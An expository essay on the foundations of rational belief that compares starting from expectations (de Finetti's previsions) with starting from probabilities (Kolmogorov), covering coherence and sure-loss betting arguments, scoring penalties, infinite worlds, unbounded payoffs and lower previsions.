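# Expectations or Probabilities as the Basic Beliefs of a Reasoning Agent

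## What does it mean to start from expectations or from probabilities?

Theories of rational belief describe how an uncertain reasoner, human or machine, ought to hold and revise its opinions. Most of these theories express opinions as numbers, and the basic numbers can be either probabilities or expectations. A probability measures how strongly the reasoner believes that something is true, while an expectation is the reasoner's estimate of how large something is. Textbooks usually begin with probabilities and work out expectations as averages. A smaller tradition, whose central figure is the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, begins with expectations and treats a probability as a special kind of expectation. The two approaches yield the same theorems on simple problems, but they differ over what a reasoner must already have in its head or memory before it counts as having beliefs.

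### An agent that expects 3

Suppose an agent wonders how many of the next ten days will be wet. The answer, X, is a *random quantity*, a number the agent is uncertain about, and it lies between 0 and 10. The agent's estimate of X is 3. This is its only opinion about X, so it has no view on whether three wet days are more likely than four, or on how likely it is that all ten days will be dry.

An *event* is something that is either true or false, such as "the first day is wet" or "at least six days are wet". Each event has an *indicator*, a random quantity that equals 1 if the event is true and 0 if it is false. X is the sum of ten indicators, one for each day being wet. A *world* settles everything the agent could be uncertain about. Here that means a complete list of which days are wet and which are dry, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds. A *probability distribution* gives every world a non-negative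 weight, with the weights summing to 1. A coarser distribution gives weights only to the eleven possible values of X.

Many distributions fit an estimate of 3 wet days. One puts all its weight on exactly three, another spreads it evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 6, and a third puts 0.7 on no wet days and 0.3 on ten. The probability of six or more wet days is 0 under the first, 1/7 under the second and 3/10 under the third. An agent that holds only the estimate of 3 has no reason to prefer any of these distributions to the others.

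An expectation of 3 wet days does limit the probabilities the agent can hold. Rougier (2015), in *APTS Notes on Statistical Inference*, gives the one-line argument, called Markov's inequality. A quantity that equals 6 when at least six days are wet and 0 otherwise never exceeds X, the number of wet days, so its expectation is at most 3. The probability of six or more wet days is therefore at most 3/6, or one half. The same argument applies to dry days, of which the agent expects 7. The probability of eight or more dry days is at most 7/8, so the probability of three or more wet days is at least 1/8. The agent's expectation thus commits it to ranges of probability for events it never thought about.

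### The two definitions

| | Probabilities-first | Expectations-first |
|---|---|---|
| The basic belief | A weight P(w) for every world w | A number E[X] for each quantity X the agent has a view on |
| What follows from it | E[X] = the sum over all worlds of P(w) × X(w) | P(A) = E[indicator of A] |
| The wet days | The agent weights 1,024 worlds and computes 3 | The agent states 3 |

The weighted sum is a definition in the left-hand column and a theorem in the right-hand column. Rougier imposes two rules on expectations: E[X] never falls below the smallest value X can take, and E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y]. Exactly one world is actual, so the indicators of all the worlds always add up to 1. If the weight of a world is defined as the expectation of its indicator, the rules make the weights non-negative and make them sum to 1, as a distribution requires. X can be written as a sum over worlds, where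 each term is the value of X in that world times the world's indicator. Taking expectations term by term then gives the weighted sum. De Finetti uses betting to argue that an agent should accept the two rules. Rougier (2016), in *Probability*, also justifies the right-hand column's definition of probability by proving that scoring true propositions 1 and false ones 0 is the only scoring whose expectations obey the laws of probability.

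With finitely many worlds, an agent that has an expectation for *every* quantity holds the same beliefs as an agent with a distribution, in different notation. *Reasoning about Expectation* (2014) describes this as a one-to-one mapping. But the proof uses the expectations of 1,024 indicators, and the agent that expects three wet days has none of them. Most of what is interesting about the expectations-first view concerns agents like this one, which have only a few expectations.

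### What "first" can mean

People who argue about whether to start from expectations or probabilities tend to conflate three claims that need separate arguments. The first is about whether expectation is defined from probability or the reverse. The second is about which numbers a person or a machine can produce and defend. The third is about which numbers take little memory to store and little computation to update when data arrive.

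None of these determines the others. For example, a programmer can accept the standard definitions and still write software that keeps only averages. A statistician can define probability from expectation and still work with full distributions. Rougier, who strongly favours expectation as the basic concept, remarks that work in statistics often starts from a distribution, whatever one's foundations.

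### Reasons to start from a distribution

The standard definitions come from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 monograph. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, by Shafer and Vovk, describes how it established the modern formalism. The English edition, *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (Kolmogorov 1950), begins with a set of elementary events, which play the role of worlds. Events are sets of these. Each event has a non-negative probability, the whole set has probability 1, and the probabilities of two events add when the events cannot both happen. Kolmogorov defines expectation three chapters later, as an integral. He grants that the theory could start from other basic concepts and says he chose event and probability for simplicity, which is a reason about definition only. He connects the axioms to experience through frequencies in repeated experiments, without reference to anyone's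 opinions.

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox started from opinions, setting out a few qualitative requirements for systems that grade the plausibility of propositions. According to Van Horn (2003), only systems isomorphic to probability theory, meaning the same up to relabelling, satisfy these requirements. Later authors had to spell out some requirements that Cox had left implicit. If the argument works, it counts against rival ways of grading belief in propositions. It does not obviously count against starting from expectations, since an agent whose probabilities are expectations of indicators obeys the same rules.

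In his 1954 theory, the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from something more basic, an agent's preferences among acts. An act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) explains that an agent whose preferences satisfy the standard axioms can be described as giving utilities to consequences and probabilities to states, and as ranking acts by expected utility. The resulting probability distribution is complete because Savage assumes that the agent can rank any two acts, which is a very demanding assumption.

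A distribution is useful in practice because it answers any question about the worlds it covers. Someone who has hired a field for ten days and will go bankrupt if six or more are wet needs the probability of that happening, and a range such as "somewhere between zero and one half" is much less useful. An expectations-first agent can treat the indicator of "six or more wet days" as another random quantity and form an expectation for it when needed. This is reasonable, but the agent needs some basis for that expectation at that point, whereas a distribution already contains the answer.

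### Reasons to start from expectations

De Finetti called an expectation that a person states directly a *prevision*, and he read it as the price at which that person would take either side of a bet. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, stresses that this expectation is the fundamental concept rather than a probability-weighted sum, and that probabilities are degrees of expectation about events. De Finetti also rejected the kind of reason Kolmogorov gave, because he held that the axioms should express what is inherent in the notion of probability and that "mathematical elegance or convenience" could not justify them.

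Starting from expectations can also be defended as more convenient. The New Zealand mathematician Peter Whittle based his textbook *Probability via Expectation*, first published in 1970, on axioms about expectation. The catalogue description of Whittle (2000) says that the standard theory "unrolls more naturally and economically this way". Kolmogorov also appealed to simplicity but started from probabilities, which suggests that simplicity won't settle which starting point is better. *Constructive Probability* (Albanese, 2026) still uses the expectations approach. It builds finance and machine learning together from previsions of finitely many gambles, on the grounds that a coherent price and a good prediction are both conditional expectations.

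The argument from judgement is the more persuasive one. People often have an estimate without having a distribution. The lecture notes *Expectation and statistical inference* use sea-level rise by 2100 as an example. Their author estimates a rise of 80 cm and thinks anything below 40 cm or above 350 cm is unlikely. The estimate comes from a jumble of beliefs about ice sheets, simulations and the habits of climate scientists, rather than from a distribution.

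The range in this example stretches much further above 80 than below it, and when a quantity is lopsided like this, its most likely value can be far from its expectation. The same notes describe a man who will leave £1m to one of his seven children, with the weekday of his death deciding which. The most likely inheritance for each child is nothing, but the seven inheritances must total £1m, so most likely values do not add up as expectations must. An agent that reports a "best guess" therefore has to know whether it is reporting the most likely value or the expectation.

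Specifying a full distribution requires far more than stating expectations. In *Posterior Belief Assessment*, Williamson and Goldstein (2015) wanted to predict ocean temperature at an unobserved depth from measurements at other depths and runs of a slow computer model. Their statistical model treats the difference between the computer model and the ocean as an independent added error. An oceanographer could immediately object that the reconstructed ocean then violates the equations of fluid motion. The model also gives one parameter a gamma distribution, though a lognormal would have done as well. Williamson and Goldstein doubt that any expert could believe every probability statement in such a model, and they treat expectation as basic when they ask how its output relates to their real opinions. Some of the difficulty, though, comes from how abstract the parameters are, and an expectation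 for an obscure correlation length is also hard to state. Their method also still relies on full models, because it takes several complete Bayesian analyses as input.

### Counting the numbers

A set of n yes-or-no quantities has 2ⁿ combinations of answers. Kolmogorov notes that the probabilities of these combinations are arbitrary except that they must sum to 1, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to choose. One can instead state the n means and the expectation of each pairwise product, which takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers. The expectations of squares add no information, because each quantity is coded as 0 or 1 and so equals its own square.

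| Yes-or-no quantities | Full joint distribution | Means and pairwise products |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 55 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 210 |
| 50 | 1,125,899,906,842,623 | 1,275 |

At one number per second, listing the 1,275 numbers would take about 21 minutes, and listing the full distribution for 50 quantities would take about 36 million years. The short list is also easier to update. Bayes linear methods revise means and covariances by linear fitting, whereas *Introduction to Bayes Linear Statistics* (Cumming and Vernon, 2010) describes the computations for a full analysis as difficult and intensive.

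The product of two indicators equals 1 only when both events happen, so all 1,275 numbers are themselves probabilities, and an agent that starts from probabilities could also specify only these. The list is short because it leaves out the other probabilities. Expectations further reduce how many numbers are needed for quantities with many values, since, as Cumming and Vernon point out, deriving one expectation of a continuous quantity from probabilities takes infinitely many of them.

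People who use distributions don't write out 2⁵⁰ weights either; they assume structure. If all 50 events are independent, 50 numbers determine the distribution, far fewer than 1,275. But independence is a strong claim about the world, and Rougier attributes the popularity of such assumptions to statisticians' preference for tractable computations.

The short list can also leave other probabilities undetermined. Suppose three events each have probability 1/2, and each pair happens together with probability 1/4. The probability that all three happen can still be anything from 0 to 1/4. Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, show how to compute such ranges by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values allowed by linear constraints. In its direct form, the calculation has one unknown for every world, so 50 events again require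 2⁵⁰ unknowns.

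## How do fair prices lead to the laws of expectation and probability?

De Finetti argued for the rules of expectation, rather than assuming them as axioms, by describing a bookmaker. Maggis (2023) translates the 1931 passage in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*. De Finetti concedes there that love or fear of risk can distort the terms on which a person makes a single bet. He then imagines someone who must run a betting business and take any bet on the same terms, "whether in one direction or the other". Unless those terms obey the theorems of probability, a clever customer can make bets that guarantee the bookmaker a loss.

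### Prices and sure losses

The agent names a price P(X) for a random quantity X, which is its prevision of X. A customer then chooses a number c, which can be positive or negative but has to be small, and the agent's gain is

c(X − P(X)).

The agent buys c units of X at its own price if c is positive, and sells |c| units at that price if c is negative. For example, a ticket might pay $1 for each wet day among the next ten, and the agent might price it at $3. If five days are wet, the agent gains $2 if the customer chose c = 1 and loses $2 if the customer chose c = −1. A random quantity treated as a payoff that someone can accept or refuse is called a *gamble*.

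Prices are *coherent* if no finite combination of such bets loses for certain. In symbols, for any priced quantities X₁, …, Xₙ and any stakes c₁, …, cₙ, the total

c₁(X₁ − P(X₁)) + … + cₙ(Xₙ − P(Xₙ))

must be zero or more in at least one world. (Infinite sets of worlds need more careful wording.) Philosophers call a combination that breaks this condition a Dutch book.

The definition adds bets together. *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2006) justifies this with the idea that if several gambles are each fair, their sum should be fair too. But an agent might like each of two bets on its own and still refuse the pair, because losing both would ruin it. This is one reason for keeping c small.

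### From prices to the rules

A coherent price lies between the lowest and highest values X can take. If P(X) is above the highest value, the customer sets c = 1 and the agent pays more for X than it can get back. An agent that prices the ten-day ticket at $11 loses at least $1. If P(X) is below the lowest value, the customer sets c = −1 and the agent sells X for less than it must later pay out.

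Coherent prices also add up. Let X be the number of wet days among the first five and Y the number among the last five, and let the agent price X at $1, Y at $1.50 and the ten-day ticket, X + Y, at $3. The customer sells the agent the ten-day ticket for $3 and buys the two five-day tickets for $2.50. Whatever the agent collects on the first it pays out on the other two, so it is 50 cents down in any weather. In general, the agent's gain from these three bets is

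[X + Y − P(X + Y)] − [X − P(X)] − [Y − P(Y)] = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X + Y).

The right-hand side contains only prices, so it is the same in every world. If P(X + Y) is greater than P(X) + P(Y), the right-hand side is negative and the agent has a sure loss. If P(X + Y) is less than P(X) + P(Y), the customer reverses all three trades, and the agent again has a sure loss. For example, if the price of the ten-day ticket were $2, the agent would sell it for $2, buy the other two for $2.50 in total, and again lose 50 cents.

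The same argument works for multiples. Betting on aX with stake 1 and on X with stake −a gives the agent aP(X) − P(aX) in every world, so P(aX) must equal aP(X). Together these results make prices *linear*, meaning that the price of any weighted sum is the weighted sum of the prices.

The laws of probability follow when the quantities are indicators. An indicator is always between 0 and 1, inclusive, so its price is too. The indicator of an event that must happen is always 1, so its price is 1. When A and B cannot both happen, the indicator of "A or B" is the sum of their indicators, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). If they can both happen, the sum counts that case twice, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

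An agent that obeys these rules is safe from sure loss. If its prices are averages computed from some probability distribution, every bet c(X − P(X)) averages zero, and so does any finite sum of such bets. A quantity that is negative in every world cannot average zero, so no such sum is a sure loss. Maggis also proves the converse, that any coherent set of prices, however small, agrees with at least one distribution. The agent that expects 3 wet days and has no other opinion is therefore coherent, and it does not have to choose among the distributions that fit.

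Coherence is also a weak requirement in that it allows an agent to price at $0 a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, even when the agent knows that A is possible. A customer who takes the ticket cannot lose and may win $1, but the agent is not *certain* to lose, because A may not happen. Schervish and colleagues use this case to distinguish coherence from the stricter condition in finance that rules out such free chances of profit.

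Coherence also does not require opinions to be sensible. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, considers someone who gives a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. This person is coherent as long as they also give 50% to his absence, but they seem to be making a mistake. On Berkovitz's reading, de Finetti would not have defended them, because he also required opinions to come from rigorous inductive reasoning on all the available information.

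### A penalty instead of a customer

De Finetti also derived the same rules in a second way. The agent states a number p for X and later incurs a penalty of (X − p)². For several quantities, the penalties add up. The agent's numbers are ruled out if some other set of numbers would give a smaller total penalty in every world.

Consider an agent that states 0.6 for A and 0.6 for "not A". Its penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not A happens. Stating 0.5 for both would give a penalty of 0.50 either way. The agent also fails the betting test, because it would pay $1.20 for two tickets that together always return $1.

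The two tests agree in general. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2013), in *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*, credit de Finetti with the proof and extend the result to a wider family of penalties. For squared error, it comes down to one identity:

(X − p)² − (X − q)² = −2(p − q)(X − p) − (p − q)².

The left-hand side is how much the agent's penalty falls if it states q instead of p. On the right, (p − q)(X − p) is its gain from a bet on X at price p with stake p − q. If some set of bets loses in every world, the agent can move each stated number slightly in the direction opposite to its stake. Summed over the bets, the first term on the right then lowers the penalty in every world in proportion to the size of the move, while the second raises it by only the square of the move, so a small enough move reduces the penalty in every world. Conversely, if rival numbers reduce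 the penalty in every world, the identity implies that the matching bets lose in every world.

Squared error also singles out the mean. For an agent that has a distribution with mean m, the expected penalty for stating q is

E[(X − q)²] = E[(X − m)²] + (m − q)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = m. With a different penalty, a different answer can be best. For example, if the agent assigns probability 0.7 to no wet days and 0.3 to ten, the mean is 3. Stating 3 gives an expected squared error of 21, while stating 0 gives 30. If the penalty were the absolute error instead, the expected penalty would be 4.2 for stating 3 and 3 for stating 0, so the agent would do better to report 0.

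A penalty is *strictly proper* for expectations if only the mean minimises its expected value. Squared error is one such penalty, and *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence* gives conditions under which other strictly proper penalties can replace it for events without breaking the agreement with the betting test.

According to Berkovitz, de Finetti came to prefer the penalty because a bookmaker and a customer play a game against each other. An agent that can guess whether the customer wants to buy or sell has a reason to state a price other than the one it thinks fair. The penalty avoids this problem because it depends only on the stated number and the true value.

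### What a few prices imply about the rest

Once an agent has coherent prices for some quantities, they limit the prices it can coherently give to others. Let Y be a quantity it has not yet priced. Linearity determines the price of any combination of multiples of the priced quantities and a fixed sum of money. If such a combination never pays more than Y, its price is a lower bound on P(Y), and if it never pays less, its price is an upper bound. De Finetti's *fundamental theorem of prevision* states that the agent can coherently choose any P(Y) from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound, inclusive, and only those values.

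With finitely many worlds, linear programming finds both ends by searching over all distributions that reproduce the stated prices. Lad and colleagues extended the method so that the agent can supply bounds, or just an ordering such as "A is at least as likely as B", instead of exact prices.

For example, let P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.7, and write t for P(A and B). The four possible worlds have these weights:

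- both A and B: t
- A only: 0.6 − t
- B only: 0.7 − t
- neither: t − 0.3

None of these can be negative, so t lies between 0.3 and 0.6. An agent that prices "A and B" at 0.2 is therefore incoherent, and the customer exploits it by selling it A and B and buying "A and B" from it:

| World | Agent buys A at 0.6 | Agent buys B at 0.7 | Agent sells "A and B" at 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
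| A only | +0.4 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| B only | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Neither | −0.6 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −1.1 |

The agent cannot choose a price from each interval independently. P(A or B) can be anything from 0.7 to 1, but it must add up to 1.3 with P(A and B), so choosing one fixes the other. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, note that an agent can extend its prices one event at a time and that the order does not restrict which final prices it can reach.

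For the agent that expects 3 wet days out of 10, Markov's inequality already caps the probability of "six or more" at 0.5. One sixth of the ten-day ticket costs 50 cents and always pays at least as much as a $1 ticket on "six or more". If the agent priced the $1 ticket at 55 cents, the customer would sell the agent that ticket, buy a sixth of the ten-day ticket for 50 cents, and make at least 5 cents. The cap cannot be lower, since a distribution with half its weight on 0 and half on 6 also has a mean of 3. Mixing that distribution with certainty of exactly 3 can give "six or more" any probability from 0 to 0.5.

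### Why one price for buying and selling?

The proof that prices add up assumes the customer can reverse every trade. An agent with separate buying and selling prices is harder to exploit. If it sells the five-day tickets for $1.20 and $1.80, it can pay up to $3 for the ten-day ticket without a sure loss on that set of trades, even if it would pay only $1 and $1.50 for the five-day tickets. So avoiding a sure loss does not by itself require an agent to name a single price, and de Finetti needs another argument for that requirement.

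One argument is that an agent obliged to buy or sell at its stated price has a reason to state its real opinion. If it does not know which side it will get, a price above that opinion makes it overpay when it has to buy, and a price below makes it accept too little when it has to sell. But this works only if the customer knows no more than the agent does. For example, the agent should not offer even odds on a coin toss to someone who has already seen how the coin landed.

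De Finetti and Savage gave another argument in 1962, which Vicig and Seidenfeld retell in euros. A vendor offers 100 tickets at prices of 1, 2, …, 100 euros, each paying 100 euros if A happens, and another 100 tickets at the same prices that pay 100 euros if A does not happen. An agent with P(A) = 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it, for a total of 2,719 euros. It gains 3,581 euros if A happens and 981 euros if not. A second agent will pay up to 53 euros for a ticket on A but will sell one only for 73 euros or more. If it buys every ticket that looks favourable on its own, it buys 53 tickets on A and 27 against, and gains 3,491 euros if A happens and 891 euros if not. The first agent, which has a single price for buying and selling, gains 90 euros more in either case.

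Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that the second agent has no reason to consider each ticket separately. Doing so is sound for an agent with one exact probability, but an agent with a range should compare whole bundles and reject any bundle that another one beats in every world. They add that the vendor is the incoherent party, since anyone can buy the 50 cheapest tickets of each kind and be certain to make 2,450 euros. So the example shows a bad way of using two prices, but it leaves open whether an agent should have two.

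De Finetti and Savage also admitted that no real person would accept all the bets the theory demands. They thought of an exact price as the one the agent would reach after enough reflection. They compared a range of probabilities to partial knowledge of a triangle. Someone who knows only its longest and shortest sides can give only a range for its area, but the triangle still has one area. The comparison assumes that the agent has an exact opinion to discover, which a person with a vague opinion would deny.

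### When money changes its value

Even when an agent is willing to name a single price, that price may not reveal its beliefs. Matolcsi asks how one would use bets to find someone's probability of hyperinflation in the next ten years. Ten dollars paid out during hyperinflation would be worth very little, so someone who thinks hyperinflation is fairly likely may still turn down a bet on it at generous odds.

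To put numbers on this, take an agent that gives hyperinflation a probability of 10% and thinks a dollar would then have a hundredth of its normal value. Let q be the price at which it would take either side of a $1 bet on hyperinflation, with all payments made afterwards. The value it expects to gain must balance the value it expects to lose:

0.1 × 0.01 × (1 − q) = 0.9 × q.

This gives q ≈ 0.0011, so the agent bets as if the probability were about 0.1%. It is still coherent, because its price for "no hyperinflation" is about 0.9989, so the two prices add up to 1 and no customer can guarantee that it loses money. The squared-error penalty gives the same 0.0011 if the agent pays the penalty in dollars.

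The sure-loss argument therefore shows that an agent's dollar prices must behave like probabilities, but not that they are its probabilities. The prices can depend on the currency in which bets pay. In their 2006 paper, Schervish and colleagues describe three states of the world that have equal prices when bets pay in dollars. A euro is worth $1.10 in the first state and $1.20 in the second. If bets pay in euros, the prices of those two states must be in the ratio 1.10 to 1.20, even though the agent's beliefs have not changed.

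The usual reply to worries about money is to keep the stakes small. A second million is worth less to most people than the first, but a second cent is worth about as much as the first. Vicig and Seidenfeld point out that capping the stakes doesn't weaken the argument, because the customer can scale every bet down and the loss is still certain. Small stakes deal with the effect of getting richer, but not with hyperinflation, where a cent loses the same 99% of its value as a dollar and the size of the stake cancels out of the equation above. They also give people less reason to care about their answers, which was another of de Finetti's worries.

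Paying the agent in utility, meaning units of whatever it values, would solve both problems. But the obvious way to measure utility is to watch the agent choose between lotteries whose probabilities it already knows. Savage's theory derives both utilities and probabilities from preferences. To separate the two, it assumes that a consequence is worth the same to the agent in every state. Dollars don't meet this condition, so the agent needs a prize that does.

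Matolcsi tries two. The first is the experience of eating a piece of chocolate. An event has a probability of 10% if the agent is indifferent between getting chocolate if the event happens and getting it if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.10. Inflation no longer matters, but the value of repeated experiences does. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory after each waking. At every waking she chooses between chocolate if the coin landed heads and chocolate if a fresh random number falls below p. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, she is indifferent when ½ = ½p + ½(2p), which gives p = 1/3. If an identical second chocolate adds nothing, she cares only about getting at least one, so she is indifferent when ½ = ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²), which gives p ≈ 0.382. Her "probability"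 of heads therefore depends on how much she values a second chocolate after forgetting the first.

The second prize is a new happy planet, so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. Hyperinflation therefore doesn't change its value, and Matolcsi thinks that using it returns Beauty's probability to 1/3. The prize fails on stranger questions. If the bet is on whether we live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside the simulation or outside it. If the bet is on how many alien civilisations exist, one more happy planet may be worth less in a crowded universe. Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are a useful abstraction for everyday matters such as rain and inflation, but that for the stranger questions we should ask which bet or action is at issue.

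A commenter on the post objects that "how likely is this?" and "how would I bet on it?" are different questions, even when they have the same answer. De Finetti may well have agreed. Berkovitz argues that he meant bets to measure opinions that people already hold, since his worries about the value of money would make no sense if the price were the probability by definition. On this reading, a dollar bet on hyperinflation measures the agent's opinion poorly, but the agent's probability is still 10%. De Finetti also assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify, because a bet on anything else never pays out. This might exclude some of the questions about simulations.

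If prices only measure opinions, proving that prices must be coherent does not prove that opinions must be. Critics similarly object that the threat of losing money gives an agent a practical reason to obey the laws of probability, but no reason to think that doing so makes its beliefs more accurate. Berkovitz replies on de Finetti's behalf that opinions are instruments for coping with uncertainty, so a practical reason is the right kind. This is a reasonable reply for an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because incoherent opinions can make it lose something it values equally in wet and dry weather. The reply is harder to apply where no payoff has such a stable value.

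## When does the choice of starting point make a difference?

The choice of starting point makes no difference for an agent that considers finitely many worlds and has a coherent expectation for every quantity. Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, prove that exactly one probability distribution produces those expectations. It is unique because two distributions that assign an event different probabilities also give its indicator different expectations.

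Besides coherence, the theorem assumes that there are finitely many worlds and that the agent has a single price for each quantity, at which it will both buy and sell. With finitely many worlds, every quantity has a largest and a smallest value and is a finite sum of multiples of indicators. When one of these conditions fails, prices and distributions either no longer match or match only under an extra assumption.

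### Infinitely many worlds

Suppose someone will pick a positive integer and the agent regards every integer as equally likely. A ticket that pays $1 if the number is 7 must then have the same price as such a ticket on any other number. If that price were even a billionth of a dollar, tickets on two billion numbers would cost $2 and together pay at most $1. The price must therefore be 0, even though a ticket that pays $1 whatever the number is must cost $1.

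These prices are coherent. Even if a customer gets free tickets on a million numbers from the agent, the agent loses nothing if a different number is picked. Schervish and colleagues note that many coherent sets of prices give every integer probability 0. Such prices obey *finite additivity*, which means that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. They violate *countable additivity*, which extends the rule to infinite sequences of events, because the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 0 although one of these numbers must come up.

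If the customer could take infinitely many tickets at once, it would take one on every number for free, and the agent would certainly lose $1. De Finetti tested only finite combinations, which is reasonable if the test is meant to describe bets people could actually make. The lottery has a strange consequence even without infinitely many bets. Suppose the agent will see two numbers, picked separately. If the first is 1,000, the agent is certain that the second is larger, because it gives "at most 1,000" probability 0. The same holds for any other first number, so the agent knows in advance that whichever number it sees first, it will be sure the other is larger.

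Kolmogorov excluded such lotteries with a separate axiom for infinite sets of worlds, which he defended as expedient. A theory that starts from expectations can add a matching axiom, which requires that if non-negative quantities X₁, X₂, X₃, … never decrease along the sequence and approach X in every world, their expectations approach E[X]. In the lottery, let Xₙ be 1 if the number drawn is at most n and 0 otherwise. Every Xₙ has expectation 0, but the sequence approaches 1 in every world, and the expectation of 1 is 1, so the axiom rules the lottery out.

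The *Daniell integral*, a classical construction that defines expectation first and derives probabilities from it, includes a continuity condition of this kind. Schervish and colleagues describe de Finetti's previsions as what remains of the Daniell integral when only finite additivity is required. T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020) adopt the axiom in *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes*, which uses separate buying and selling prices. They want to price quantities that depend on an unending process, such as the time taken to reach a given state.

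Either starting point is thus compatible with either kind of additivity. Even if the agent accepts only finite additivity, its probabilities for all events still determine its price for every *bounded* quantity, meaning one whose values all lie between two fixed numbers. Quantities with finitely many values can approximate any bounded quantity as closely as one likes, and their prices follow from the prices of events. So having infinitely many worlds is not enough to make the choice of starting point matter.

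### Payoffs with no upper limit

Unbounded quantities do separate them. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and let N be the number of tosses. The probability that N = k is 1/2ᵏ, and the weighted average of N is

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2.

Schervish and colleagues conclude that a coherent agent that accepts all these probabilities, but not the continuity axiom, may price a ticket worth $N at $2 or any higher amount, including infinity. A ticket that pays $N if N is at most 10, and nothing otherwise, costs about $1.99. The full ticket always pays at least as much, so its price can't be lower, and raising the cut-off brings this lower bound as close to $2 as one likes. There is no upper bound, because any finite collection of bets on events has a maximum payout and N has no maximum.

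Two agents can therefore agree about the probability of every event while one prices N at $2 and the other at $50. On the expectations-first view, the price of N is a further opinion that the probabilities do not determine. That opinion can be very odd, though. The agent that pays $50 for N values "N, but never more than a million" at less than $2. However high the cap is set, the agent still values the capped version at less than $2, so it attributes more than $48 to payoffs above the cap. Someone who finds this absurd has a good reason to accept the continuity axiom, which forces the price to be exactly $2.

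The *St Petersburg* game pays $2ᴺ instead. Its distribution is equally ordinary, but every term in the weighted average is 2ᵏ × 1/2ᵏ = 1, so the sum is infinite. No finite price is coherent. If the agent named $30, a customer could buy the ticket at that price and sell the agent a version that pays only if heads comes within 31 tosses, for its fair price of $31. The limited version never pays more than the full ticket, so the customer makes at least $1.

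Schervish and colleagues extend coherence to this case by treating an infinite price as a one-sided offer: the agent will buy the ticket at any finite price but will not sell it at any finite price. In the formula for the agent's gain, c(X − P(X)), some finite number replaces P(X), and the stake c cannot be negative. As before, no finite combination of accepted bets may be certain to lose. An agent that pays $1,000,000 for the St Petersburg ticket passes this test, since it profits if the first heads arrives on toss 20 or later, which has a 1 in 524,288 chance of happening. The same problem arises for a game that pays 2ᴺ units of utility, so it remains even if money loses value in large amounts.

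De Finetti's penalty test needs a similar repair. If a quantity has an infinite mean, its expected squared error is infinite whatever number the agent states, so the agent cannot use it to choose between answers. Schervish and colleagues replace the infinite price with finite numbers that lie between it and the rival forecast, and prove that the penalty test and the betting test still agree.

An expectations-first agent has an advantage when two infinite expectations offset each other. Suppose Ann and Bob each play their own St Petersburg game, and a contract pays Ann's winnings minus Bob's. Under the usual definition this contract has no expectation, because it would be infinity minus infinity. De Finetti's fundamental theorem, in the version that Schervish and colleagues prove, guarantees that the contract has at least one coherent price. Here any price is coherent, even $1,000, because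 no combination of the available bets bounds the contract from above or below. Coherence therefore doesn't require a price of 0, but the agent can choose 0 because the two games are alike, and can then trade the contract even though the distribution gives it no average.

### Separate buying and selling prices

An agent that pays at most $1 for a ticket and sells it for no less than $1.20 can avoid sure loss. A theory of such agents can start from the gambles they would accept instead of from prices. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, trace this approach through Smith and Williams to the statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book made it influential. A gamble is *desirable* if the agent commits itself to taking whatever it pays, including losses. A coherent set of desirable gambles meets four conditions:

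- It contains every gamble that cannot lose and might win.
- It does not contain the gamble that always pays zero.
- If it contains a gamble, it contains every positive multiple of that gamble.
- If it contains two gambles, it contains their sum.

Buying X for $3 is the same as accepting the gamble X − 3, so the set determines the agent's prices. The *lower prevision* L(X) is the highest price at which the agent would buy X, and the *upper prevision* U(X) is the lowest price at which it would sell. (Strictly, these are limits that the agent's acceptable prices approach.) If L and U agree on every gamble, they are de Finetti's previsions. Otherwise L obeys slightly weaker rules than a single price does:

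- L(X) is at least the lowest value X can take.
- L(aX) = aL(X) for any positive number a.
- L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y).

The last rule replaces the requirement that prices add up. The inequality can be strict because one gamble may pay off when the other loses. An agent with no idea whether tomorrow will be wet might pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if it is wet, and nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if it is dry. It should still pay up to $1 for the pair, because exactly one of the tickets will pay out.

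An agent can also get these prices from probabilities. Suppose it considers a *set* of distributions reasonable and values X at the lowest mean that any of them gives. This *lower expectation* satisfies the three rules. Conversely, if the agent has a lower price for every gamble, those prices determine exactly one set of distributions that is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains its boundary). Such a set is called a *credal set*. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) describes how to recover it by keeping every distribution whose mean for each gamble is at least that gamble's lower price.

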